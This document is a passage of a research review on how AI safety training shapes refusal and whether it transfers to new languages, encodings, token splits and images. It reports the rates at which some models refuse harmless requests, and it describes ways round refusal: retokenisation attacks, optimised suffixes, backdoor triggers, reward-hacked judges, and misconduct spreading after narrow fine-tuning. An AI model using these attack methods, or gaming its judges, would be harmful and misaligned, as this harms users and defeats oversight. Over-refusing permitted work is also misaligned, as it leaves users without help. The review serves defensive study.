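OpenAI's safe-completions method, described earlier, shifted safety training from judging the request to judging the answer. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose among three responses: a full answer if the request was harmless, a general answer without operational detail if it was riskier, and a refusal with safe alternatives if even general help would be harmful.

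OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which is now based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier rather than on whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model can therefore describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but can't give practical instructions. It should still refuse if a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

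Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, the new method raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score 3. The remaining safety failures were also less severe. All of this evidence concerns refusal and harmful answers. Because the prompts came from ordinary use, the results don't show how well the method works on forms of input left out of training.

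A test of whether a response gives practical help applies however a request is worded, and it can also cover harms that a list of forbidden topics leaves out. But OpenAI still assigns each safety prompt to a category with its own policy, so someone has to decide which category a new kind of harm belongs in.

The judge's abilities also matter. Suppose an encoded answer is harmful but scores 1 for helpfulness, and the judge misses the harm 70% of the time. The judge gives the answer a safety score of 1 when it misses the harm and 0 otherwise, so the answer earns an average reward of 0.7. A refusal with safe alternatives that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns only 0.6, so reinforcement learning would teach the model to comply in that encoding. Adding unfamiliar input forms to the training prompts could therefore do harm unless the judge can read the answers. The problem is greater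 for technical skills in which the model surpasses the judge, because the judge may not recognise what an answer makes possible.

### Rewarding general traits

A developer could also try to train a model's general character, so that it behaves well even where no rule applies. Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly elsewhere. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tested whether good behaviour could spread in the same way.

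The idea depends on different kinds of good conduct having something in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by comparing OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of existing evaluations. The average correlation between how two evaluations ranked the models was only about 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. That was still more than chance would produce, and a single common pattern explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% in randomly shuffled data. So there seems to be a general tendency to behave well, but it is weak, and a model's score on one evaluation is a poor guide to its score on most others.

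The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user wants the lights on 620 working warehouse robots to look brighter for an important visit in 50 minutes, and the change requires new control software. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic improvement and updates at most a few robots that are charging. The researchers aimed for cases that a model couldn't solve by refusing or by being agreeable.

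In the main experiment, these conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations testing the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average, and the model trained on the mixed data scored 0.607. The researchers then tested whether the improvement spread to evaluations that others had built independently, and repeated the training with some domains left out.

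| Domains in the added 5% of data | Results compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| All twelve | Better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points across all 53 |
| Health only | Better on 17 evaluations outside health |
| All except health and science | Better across 10 health and mental-health evaluations |

In the main experiment, 30 of the 53 differences were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines. The runs that left some domains out of the training data are more relevant to untested skills. The model trained only on health conversations became less deceptive and less likely to cheat on coding tasks, although none of the added data concerned code. Overlap between the subjects of the training data and the tests can't easily explain this improvement.

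However, most of the named evaluations measure honesty, deception and reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored. A few are closer to measuring refusal, such as AgentHarm, which gives a model harmful multi-step tasks. A model can also be honest without refusing, by answering a harmful question truthfully and cautiously. The models already knew a good deal about health and code, so the experiment tested whether conduct spread to familiar subjects missing from the added data. It did not test whether conduct spread to an encoding or language that the model had only just learned.

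The model with trait training was also better than the baseline at resisting prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona, and it remained just as responsive to prompts for helpful health advice. It was more resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

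### Documents about good behaviour

Three months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) had reported a less encouraging result. The experiment used midtraining, an additional stage between pretraining and post-training. It built on work by Tice and colleagues, who had found that documents describing well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems could shift a model's behavior in the same direction.

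OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems chose to behave well, and another on the same number in which they behaved badly. The third received neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and code, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour highest. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had reported, and they shrank on questions further from the documents. In open-ended conversations, the two versions trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on none. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour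 did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. On tasks the models carried out on their own, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggested that the documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, however the fictional systems in them behaved. Results on most evaluations also improved as reinforcement learning went on, and that effect was larger than any effect of the documents. The tests covered deception, blackmail, sabotage and similar conduct, so they don't show whether documents about refusal would help a model refuse in a new language.

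The two OpenAI results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways. In the trait experiment, the model practised good behaviour and received rewards for it during the last stage of training. In the midtraining experiment, it read stories about other systems before a long stage of training on unrelated tasks. Practice may generalise better than reading, or the last stage of training may have more influence.

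Documents might also work by changing what a model learns from later examples. Anthropic trained some models on documents about one set of values and others on documents about a second set, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed preferences about literature, transport and art in line with the values in its documents. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese examples. In a more realistic test, models fine-tuned on simple conversations behaved better in complex tasks if they had first been trained on such documents.

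A few refusals in English are consistent with many rules, including "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English". If a model has already read why its developer wants it to refuse, it may be more likely to learn the broader rule. OpenAI's experiment could not have detected this effect, because it included no safety training after the documents. Neither company's experiment tested the effect with new input forms.

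### When to introduce safety data

Safety material in pretraining may have another advantage, because a model learns most of its languages and encodings at that stage. Material introduced early can be in place before some of those skills develop, while post-training refusals come after all of them.

Sam and colleagues varied when such material entered a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens. The models that received it from the start distinguished harmful text from harmless text most clearly, but they were not the safest under ordinary sampling. To test a way of using that clearer distinction, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict the marker when text became harmful. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely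 to lead to the marker.

The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model produced its answers:

| When the researchers tested the model | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with the marker search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% of the way through | The beginning |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% of the way through | The beginning |
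| After further training on mathematics | About 20% of the way through | The beginning |

Attacks that add optimised strings of characters to a request were an exception. Against these, the marker search worked best in models that received the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the point at which models received the material made no noticeable difference.

Starting early did little harm. Average scores on tests of general ability ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and models that received the material from the beginning scored highest. They also refused slightly fewer harmless requests with ordinary sampling, but slightly more with the marker search.

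Models that were given safety material earlier also saw more of it in total, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. But the safest models under ordinary sampling had not seen the most, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language first, because safety material introduced too early could teach it shallow rules of thumb.

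This study measured refusal and harmful compliance, unlike the midtraining and trait experiments. But its models were small, and it did not track when they learned particular languages or codes. A direct test would introduce a new encoding at different points in pretraining and compare how often the models refused harmful requests written in it. The marker search is promising for untested input forms because it uses the model's own ability to detect harm, but it would fail wherever the model didn't detect it.

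### Broadening the training set

If a model behaves less well in situations unlike its training data, a developer can try to broaden that data. One proposal is to train models on more kinds of decision, including ones that a chat assistant rarely faces, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with a great deal of power. For each decision, the developer would also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the language, the conversation length and the available tools. Ordinary tasks could still make up most of the training, which would limit the cost.

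The benefit depends on how similar new cases are to the training data. Some of the languages that Neuwinger and colleagues held out, such as Bosnian, had close relatives in the training data. A cipher would have none if all the training examples were in natural languages. Adding more languages might improve coverage of other languages without making the training data any more similar to a cipher.

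The main objection is that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. A developer who trains a model on temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees can see that 200 is outside that range. Text has no obvious scale like this, and the thousands of numbers in a model's internal state mostly have no fixed meaning on their own. A developer can tell that a text is unfamiliar from the low probability the model assigns to it, but not which unfamiliar feature might make refusal fail.

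Covering every combination of request properties isn't practical either. Ten properties with five options each would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, and twenty would give about 95 trillion. Broad training can work only if the model learns to treat most of these properties separately, so that seeing each option a few times is enough. The good transfer between languages suggests that models sometimes do this, but often they may not, given the poor transfer between kinds of attack in the study of models with specialised subnetworks.

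Even broad data can leave the intended rule ambiguous. A model might learn to be honest always, or only when somebody can check. If a judge can check the answer in every training example, both rules fit the data, and adding more subjects or languages doesn't separate them. The developer needs examples where the two rules lead to different behaviour, and has to suspect the difference before writing them. Invented scenarios may also look artificial, and a model that can recognise them might learn to behave well in apparent tests but less well in ordinary use.

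A developer can still measure whether broader training helps by leaving an entire property of the inputs out of training. For example, it could train on many languages, topics and conversation lengths but no encodings, then test the model on several encodings it reads well. If the model also refused harmful requests in those encodings, the developer could repeat the experiment with a different property left out, such as tool use. Success on several unrelated properties would be better evidence about how the model handles unknown input forms than success on another dozen languages.

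## Training on internal representations and on consistent answers

A developer who broadens the training data has to decide which properties of a request to vary. With latent adversarial training, the developer doesn't have to make that decision, because the method varies the model's internal activations instead of its input. Consistency training varies the input, but nobody has to write the right answer, because the training target is the model's own answer to a familiar version of the request.

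### Latent adversarial training

"Latent" here refers to activations inside the model, not to undiscovered capabilities. The training algorithm searches for a small change to those activations that makes the model give a harmful answer. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model answers safely despite the change, and repeats both steps throughout training.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a model as two functions. One, *f*, turns a request *x* into activations, and the other, *g*, turns those activations into probabilities for each possible answer. The inner step looks for the most damaging change, δ:

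choose δ to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The outer step trains the model against it:

choose θ to minimise the sum over all requests of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), safe answer)

The loss *L* is low when the model gives the named answer a high probability. θ stands for the model's parameters, which determine both *f* and *g*. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The researchers changed activations at four layers spread evenly through the network and only at the positions where the model reads the request.

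This could protect against inputs that nobody has thought of, because an input can affect the answer only through the activations it produces. Suppose a harmful request in an unfamiliar encoding produces nearly the same activations as its English version, but with a weaker signal of harm. The search could find similar activations by starting from the English request, without any examples of the encoding. The method assumes that harmful requests in the unknown form produce activations close to those the search explores. Raising ε covers more such requests but may disrupt the model's ordinary behaviour.

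### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The main tests of this idea use backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training data and that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a secret phrase, activates it. Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger resembles extending a model's refusals to requests in an unknown form, although a backdoor comes from deliberate training and a latent skill usually does not.

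Sheshadri and colleagues studied five models that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret phrase. They used DPO to train each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without the latent attack, and never included the phrase in training. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. DPO with the latent attack greatly weakened the backdoors but did not entirely remove their effect. With the phrase present, one model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO alone and 2.7 after DPO with the latent attack. That last version scored 4.3 without the phrase. In the least successful case, the score with the phrase rose from −4.6 to 0.0, compared with 3.9 without it.

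All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and ε. The researchers knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was, since they trained against harmful answers. They did not test refusal in an unfamiliar language or encoding. In a side experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, the effect carried over to questions in Spanish, but it mostly carried over without the latent attack too.

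Later results are mixed. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested BEEAR, another method of this kind from 2024, on backdoors that switched off refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with their own method, which plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests containing the unknown trigger.

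| Unknown trigger | No defence | BEEAR | Second backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR left most of the style backdoor in place. It nearly removed the random-string backdoor, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

The newer method works because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, different kinds of trigger often caused changes with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor could greatly weaken others.

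The assumption that two backdoors share a representation failed when the backdoors had different purposes. Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a backdoor that made a model insult its users, but this did not reliably remove another that switched off refusal. This suggests that the approach is more likely to work for new input forms than for new kinds of harm. A harmful request in a new encoding still leads to a familiar kind of harmful answer, whereas a new kind of harm may not use the same internal mechanism.

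*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in a few internal directions in Llama-2-7B. The model became harder to attack by removing a refusal direction taken from another model, but easier to attack by removing its own. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) made the training more efficient, but tested it only on models that classify text rather than write answers.

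### Consistency training

In consistency training, a developer presents one request in two forms and penalises the model for treating them differently. Let *x* be the familiar form and *x*′ the other one. The output version of the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of responses:

*D* = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*(*y* | *x*′)]

The sum runs over every possible response *y*. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives response *y* to the familiar form, and *Q*(*y* | *x*′) is the probability that the model in training gives that response to the other form. *D* is zero when the two distributions match.

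Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time in English and 60% in some encoding. If refusing and complying are the only responses, *D* is about 0.42. Raising refusal in the encoding to 95% cuts *D* to about 0.01. Real models have too many possible responses to sum over them all, so developers sample a response and compare the models' predictions one token at a time. The internal version of the penalty uses the squared distance between the activations that the two forms of the request produce.

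In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded plainly but answered when they were surrounded by role-play or other distracting text. Training the model to give the same refusals in both cases cut harmful compliance from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered on another test fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Training it to match its activations on the plain requests cut harmful compliance only to 52.2%, but it still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

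The researchers included no examples to discourage over-refusal, and they expect such examples to help. Their tests mixed familiar and new kinds of distracting text, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from transfer. One advantage is that the developer can generate new targets whenever the safety policy changes, because the targets come from the current model.

The method can only spread behaviour that the model already has. Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused in plain form. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied cases where the original behaviour is bad. They trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, which led the models to confirm wrong answers too. Matching activations then made this worse by an average of 18.8 percentage points. In models trained to game their tasks,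 the same method reduced this behaviour by 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that stays stable across prompts and suppresses behaviour that varies.

Consistency training also weakened refusal in these experiments. The average score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who uses consistency training for some other purpose should therefore test refusal again afterwards. The risk is more direct for a new kind of harm. If the model answers such requests in English because nobody has trained it to refuse them, consistency training would teach it to answer them in every other form.

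### The same text in different tokens

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) reports the most detailed test of consistency training on an unusual input form. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, normally in the same way every time. But the same text can be split differently. For example, "river" could be a single token or two tokens, "riv" and "er". A long request has an enormous number of possible splits. Models can partly read the unusual splits even though their training text contains only the usual ones.

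These splits suit an experiment on refusal because they leave the wording, and so the meaning, unchanged. A program can also generate as many pairs as the developer wants. The attack is less of a practical threat to most chat services because a user has to control the tokens directly.

Wolf and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B, an open model. With the usual split of the text into tokens, the model gave no harmful answers. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave harmful answers on 22.8% of attempts. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging split of each request, the rate reached 40.0%.

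To test whether understanding survived, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on the model's activations for normally split text. One separated harmful from harmless requests, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They then applied both to 63 other harmful requests.

| How the request was split | Classified as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual split | 100% | 76.2% |
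| Random split with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Split chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. Splitting the text more finely weakened both the harm signal and the topic signal, so some understanding was lost. But the attack weakened the harm signal much more than random splitting did, without making the topic any harder to identify.

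Wolf and colleagues then added a refusal direction to the model's activations on attacked requests that it had answered harmfully. The model refused 78.7% of them. Its refusal mechanism still worked, but the attacked requests had not activated it. Adding the direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so this would be a poor defence.

### Mixed and one-sided training data

In the main training runs, about 28% of the prompts were harmful and the rest were harmless. The researchers split each prompt into tokens in eight random ways and trained the model to respond as the original model did to the usual split. The target answers kept their usual tokens.

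Splitting only the prompt provably leaves the best achievable predictions unchanged, because the text carries the same information however a program splits it. Splitting the answers too makes the task harder, because the model must also predict the split. For an answer with four equally likely splits, this needs two extra bits. Models trained this way also started writing with unusual splits.

The table compares harmful compliance under the attack with refusal of safe prompts written to look unsafe.

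| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Own answers, usual splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Lightly split prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on split prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency of answers | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency of activations at the end of the prompt | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Consistency of answers, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
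| Consistency of answers, harmful prompts only | – | 61.4% |

Training on heavily split prompts mattered more than the choice of penalty. The successful runs used splits that multiplied the number of tokens by 3.6 on average. When the splits multiplied it by only 1.3, training for consistent answers left harmful compliance at 16.5%. Supervised fine-tuning worked equally well against the attack but reduced accuracy on general tests more. Its over-refusal rate is uncertain, since two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

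The absolute rates of harmful compliance are also uncertain. The researchers checked 56 answers that the automatic judge had labelled unsafe in an earlier version of the experiment and found that only 39 were harmful. A second judge gave lower rates throughout but still rated every trained model safer than the original.

The last two rows show why the training data needs both kinds of prompt. A model's refusal boundary separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. When the boundary extends correctly to a new input form, each request stays on the same side after its form changes. Wolf and colleagues found that training on only one kind of prompt shifts the boundary. When every training prompt is harmful, nearly every target is a refusal, so the model can match the targets by refusing more of everything. The model trained this way refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions, up from 3.0%.

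Training only on harmless prompts removed about three-quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for split and normally split harmful requests. Yet under attack, the harm classifier recognised only 33.3% of harmful requests, compared with 31.7% before training. The training had not restored the part of the activations that refusal depends on. Likewise, a developer who teaches a model a new encoding using only harmless examples could improve the model's ability to read that encoding without extending its refusals to harmful requests written in it.

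### Transfer beyond the training pairs

The attack searched for new splits against each trained model, using requests absent from training. The fall from 40.0% to 2.0% therefore shows that refusal transferred to both unseen requests and unseen splits. Some of this protection extended to spelling mistakes. After eight random character substitutions, the original model gave harmful answers to 19.5% of the harmful requests. The two main consistency-trained models did so for at most 1%, although their training included no deliberate misspellings. The model trained only on harmless prompts did worse than the original, at 26.5%.

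Transfer was much less reliable for an attack that adds a machine-optimised string to the request. The table shows harmful compliance for three small models.

| Model | Before training | Consistency of answers | Consistency of activations at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |

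Training for consistent answers made two of the models more vulnerable. All three became less vulnerable when trained for consistent activations, but the smaller ones also became much less capable. Gemma's score fell by 54 percentage points on a mathematics test, and Llama's fell by 29 on a test of general knowledge. Gemma also produced broken text, such as one repeated word, in 41% of its responses to this attack. The researchers counted those responses as safe, so part of Gemma's apparent improvement reflects damage to the model.

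Over-refusal also varied between models. After training for consistent answers, refusal of safe prompts rose from 6% to 19% in Llama but fell from 7% to 4% in Gemma.

Generating more forms of the same prompts did not make up for having fewer prompts. With the full set of prompts, training for consistent answers reduced Llama's harmful compliance to 2.2% in sampled answers. With an eighth of the prompts, the rate was 6.0%, and adding more splits of those prompts to restore the original number of training examples raised it to 20.6%. A version of the training that matched activations throughout the answer kept the rate below 3% regardless of the number of prompts. The comparison used one training run for each setting.

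### When the developer cannot make a pair

Consistency training requires the developer to produce the second form of a request. A program can do this for token splits, base64 and ciphers with known rules, and a translator can do it for a known language. Nobody can do it for an unknown backdoor trigger.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trained text classifiers to give the same output with and without a trigger. They also used Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that if the divergence *D* is at most *d*, the probability of any outcome can differ between the two forms by at most √(*d*/2). With *d* = 0.01, a model's refusal rates in the two forms could differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

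That limit applies only to pairs whose divergence really is small. Chapagain and colleagues need a known or reconstructed trigger to build their pairs, and they give no guarantee for other triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

The developer could use the template method behind MSafeTemp to build the pairs for a language that nobody on the safety team reads. But somebody has to think of the language first, and the method still relies on a model that can write the harmful terms in that language.

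## What happens to refusal when a model gains skills later

The training methods described so far shape a model's refusals at one stage of its development. Developers often teach the model new languages, subjects or tasks later, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. After this further training, the model may stop refusing requests it used to refuse, or it may keep its old refusals without extending them to the new skill.

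### Fine-tuning on harmless data

If fine-tuning data consist of harmless questions and helpful answers, every example rewards answering, and nothing penalises a change that weakens refusal. Refusal is most vulnerable on requests that the model only just refuses. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log odds of refusal by 2 for every harmful request. A refusal rate of 88% would then fall to 50%, while a rate of 99.8% would fall only to about 98.5%.

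A model that gains skills through later training can probably still recognise harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful while it gives a harmful answer. If so, the later training has mostly weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning on harmless data changes refusal in six small open-weight models. They used a language model to write 1,000 questions and answers in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on each language, then tested it on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the fine-tuning language. The table shows how many of those requests the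 smallest model in each family answered before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Answered in English | Answered in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
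| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma answered far more unsafe requests after fine-tuning on each language except Irish, whose translations were the least accurate. Even with a gentler training setting, fine-tuning on English raised the share of unsafe requests it answered in English from 30.2% to 44.1%. Qwen3 answered fewer unsafe requests after training, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so the training may simply have damaged it.

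The rates in Portuguese and Hindi are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may also have improved the models' command of those languages. Suppose Gemma refused 40% of the Portuguese requests it understood, both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the share it understood from 30% to 100%. Exposure would rise from 18% to 60%, almost exactly as observed. Better comprehension can't explain the rise in English, which the model presumably understood well from the start. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found an extreme case in Hausa, where an untrained base model looked very safe because it couldn't write fluent Hausa.

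Testing only in English can also miss the damage. After fine-tuning on Portuguese, the larger Gemma-3-4B answered four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning on non-English languages generally made the same model answer fewer unsafe requests in English, so a developer who repeated only the English test would probably have concluded that the model had become safer.

Changes in the models' general knowledge scores, another easy check, didn't consistently track changes in safety either. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction that separates unsafe requests from harmless ones in each model's activations. English data moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the models trained on English often stayed closest to their original behaviour.

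Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal much more in some models than in others. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared standard models with models that had received safety material during pretraining. After safety fine-tuning, all the models rarely gave harmful answers. Further training on school mathematics problems then nearly quadrupled the standard models' harmful compliance rate, but raised the other models' rate only slightly. This is an argument for starting safety training early, even if early safety data doesn't make a model safer at release.

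### Teaching a language after safety training

Continued pretraining teaches a model a language or subject by training it on a large amount of ordinary text. The text contains no conversations with an assistant, so the model gets no practice at following instructions or refusing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that training a model on a new or invented language can weaken its safety even when all the data are harmless.

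In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) taught languages to OLMo 2 models that had already received instruction and safety training. They used 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. English is at least 840 times as common as any of these languages in the web crawl that supplied most of the models' pretraining text.

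When the researchers let training change every parameter, the models' scores on English tests of conversation and following instructions fell by about a third. To prevent this, they ran 500 examples from the original instruction data through the model, rated each parameter by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals reaching it, and froze the half of the parameter columns with the highest totals. With those columns frozen, scores fell by 5.9% in the smaller model and 4.7% in the larger one. On an English safety test, the method also did better than the other ways of adapting the models.

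That test measures whether the models' existing safety training still worked. The researchers tested the models in the new languages on translation, summarising, reading and reasoning, but not on safety.

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, tried a different approach with Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori. They taught each language to the base version of Google's Gemma-3, which had not received Google's safety training, and then taught the resulting specialist to follow instructions. Finally, they merged it with Google's finished assistant by adding up parameter changes. For Chichewa, the formula was

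merged = base + 0.4 × (assistant − base) + 0.6 × (specialist − base)

where each name stands for the full list of that model's parameters. The merged model with 4 billion parameters averaged 50.9 on tests in Chichewa, compared with 36.9 for Google's assistant. The table shows its results on two English tests.

| Model | Toxicity benchmark (higher is better) | Toxic continuations (lower is better) |
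|---|---|---|
| Google's assistant | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa specialist | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Merged model | 77.6 | 1.44 |

Merging recovered most of the assistant's safety on these tests while keeping only 40% of the parameter changes from Google's post-training. The specialist never had that post-training, so its poor scores don't measure forgetting. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging alone can guarantee safety across languages.

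Neither study measured refusal of harmful requests in the newly taught language. The closest evidence comes from Li, Sovrano and colleagues, who taught invented codes to a safety-trained model. The model kept refusing in English but often complied in the codes. The result might differ for a natural language, since a model learns it from far more text and may connect it more closely to languages it already knows.

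A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by repeating refusal training after teaching the model the language. The model can then read the language before the repeated training begins, as in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, where refusal spread well to most held-out languages.

### Adding vision

To let a language model process pictures, developers usually add an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a series of activations. A small connector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. Developers train the connector, and often the language model too, on captions and questions about pictures.

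Training a language model to read images can weaken refusal in the same way as other harmless fine-tuning if it changes the model's parameters. Freezing those parameters prevents this, but the model may still fail to refuse harmful requests that arrive as pictures. A photograph of a written request may not produce the same activations as the typed request. Similarly, in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, splitting the same words into unusual tokens weakened the signal of harm.

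To tell these problems apart, a tester can send the model the same typed requests before and after the vision training, and then send them as pictures. More harmful answers to the typed requests after the training would mean that existing refusals had weakened. If those answers were no more harmful than before, but the answers to the pictures were, then refusal had not transferred. The tester also has to check that the model can read the pictures.

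Users can also use pictures to make requests that have no typed equivalent in the safety data. A question about how to use "this" may be harmless on its own but dangerous next to a photograph of a particular device. The model has to combine the question and the photograph to notice the harm, and training it to refuse requests shown as pictures of text may not teach it to do that.

### How bad conduct spreads from a narrow task

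Harmless training data can weaken refusal as a side effect. If the data contain bad answers on one narrow task, the model can also start to behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported this in models trained to write insecure code.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found the same effect with wrong answers in many other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect.

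To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding the pattern to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less common.

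The bad conduct may spread because the base model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning can make wrong answers about cars more likely by strengthening a general pattern for bad characters, which also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing vulnerable code, it became misaligned on other tasks too. The effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so existing safety training offered some protection.

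A developer is unlikely to reward wrong answers on purpose, but data for a new skill may contain mistakes. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. Models gave fewer misaligned answers as the share of correct data rose. When most of the data were wrong, subtle errors tended to do more damage than obvious ones, and they are also harder to filter out.

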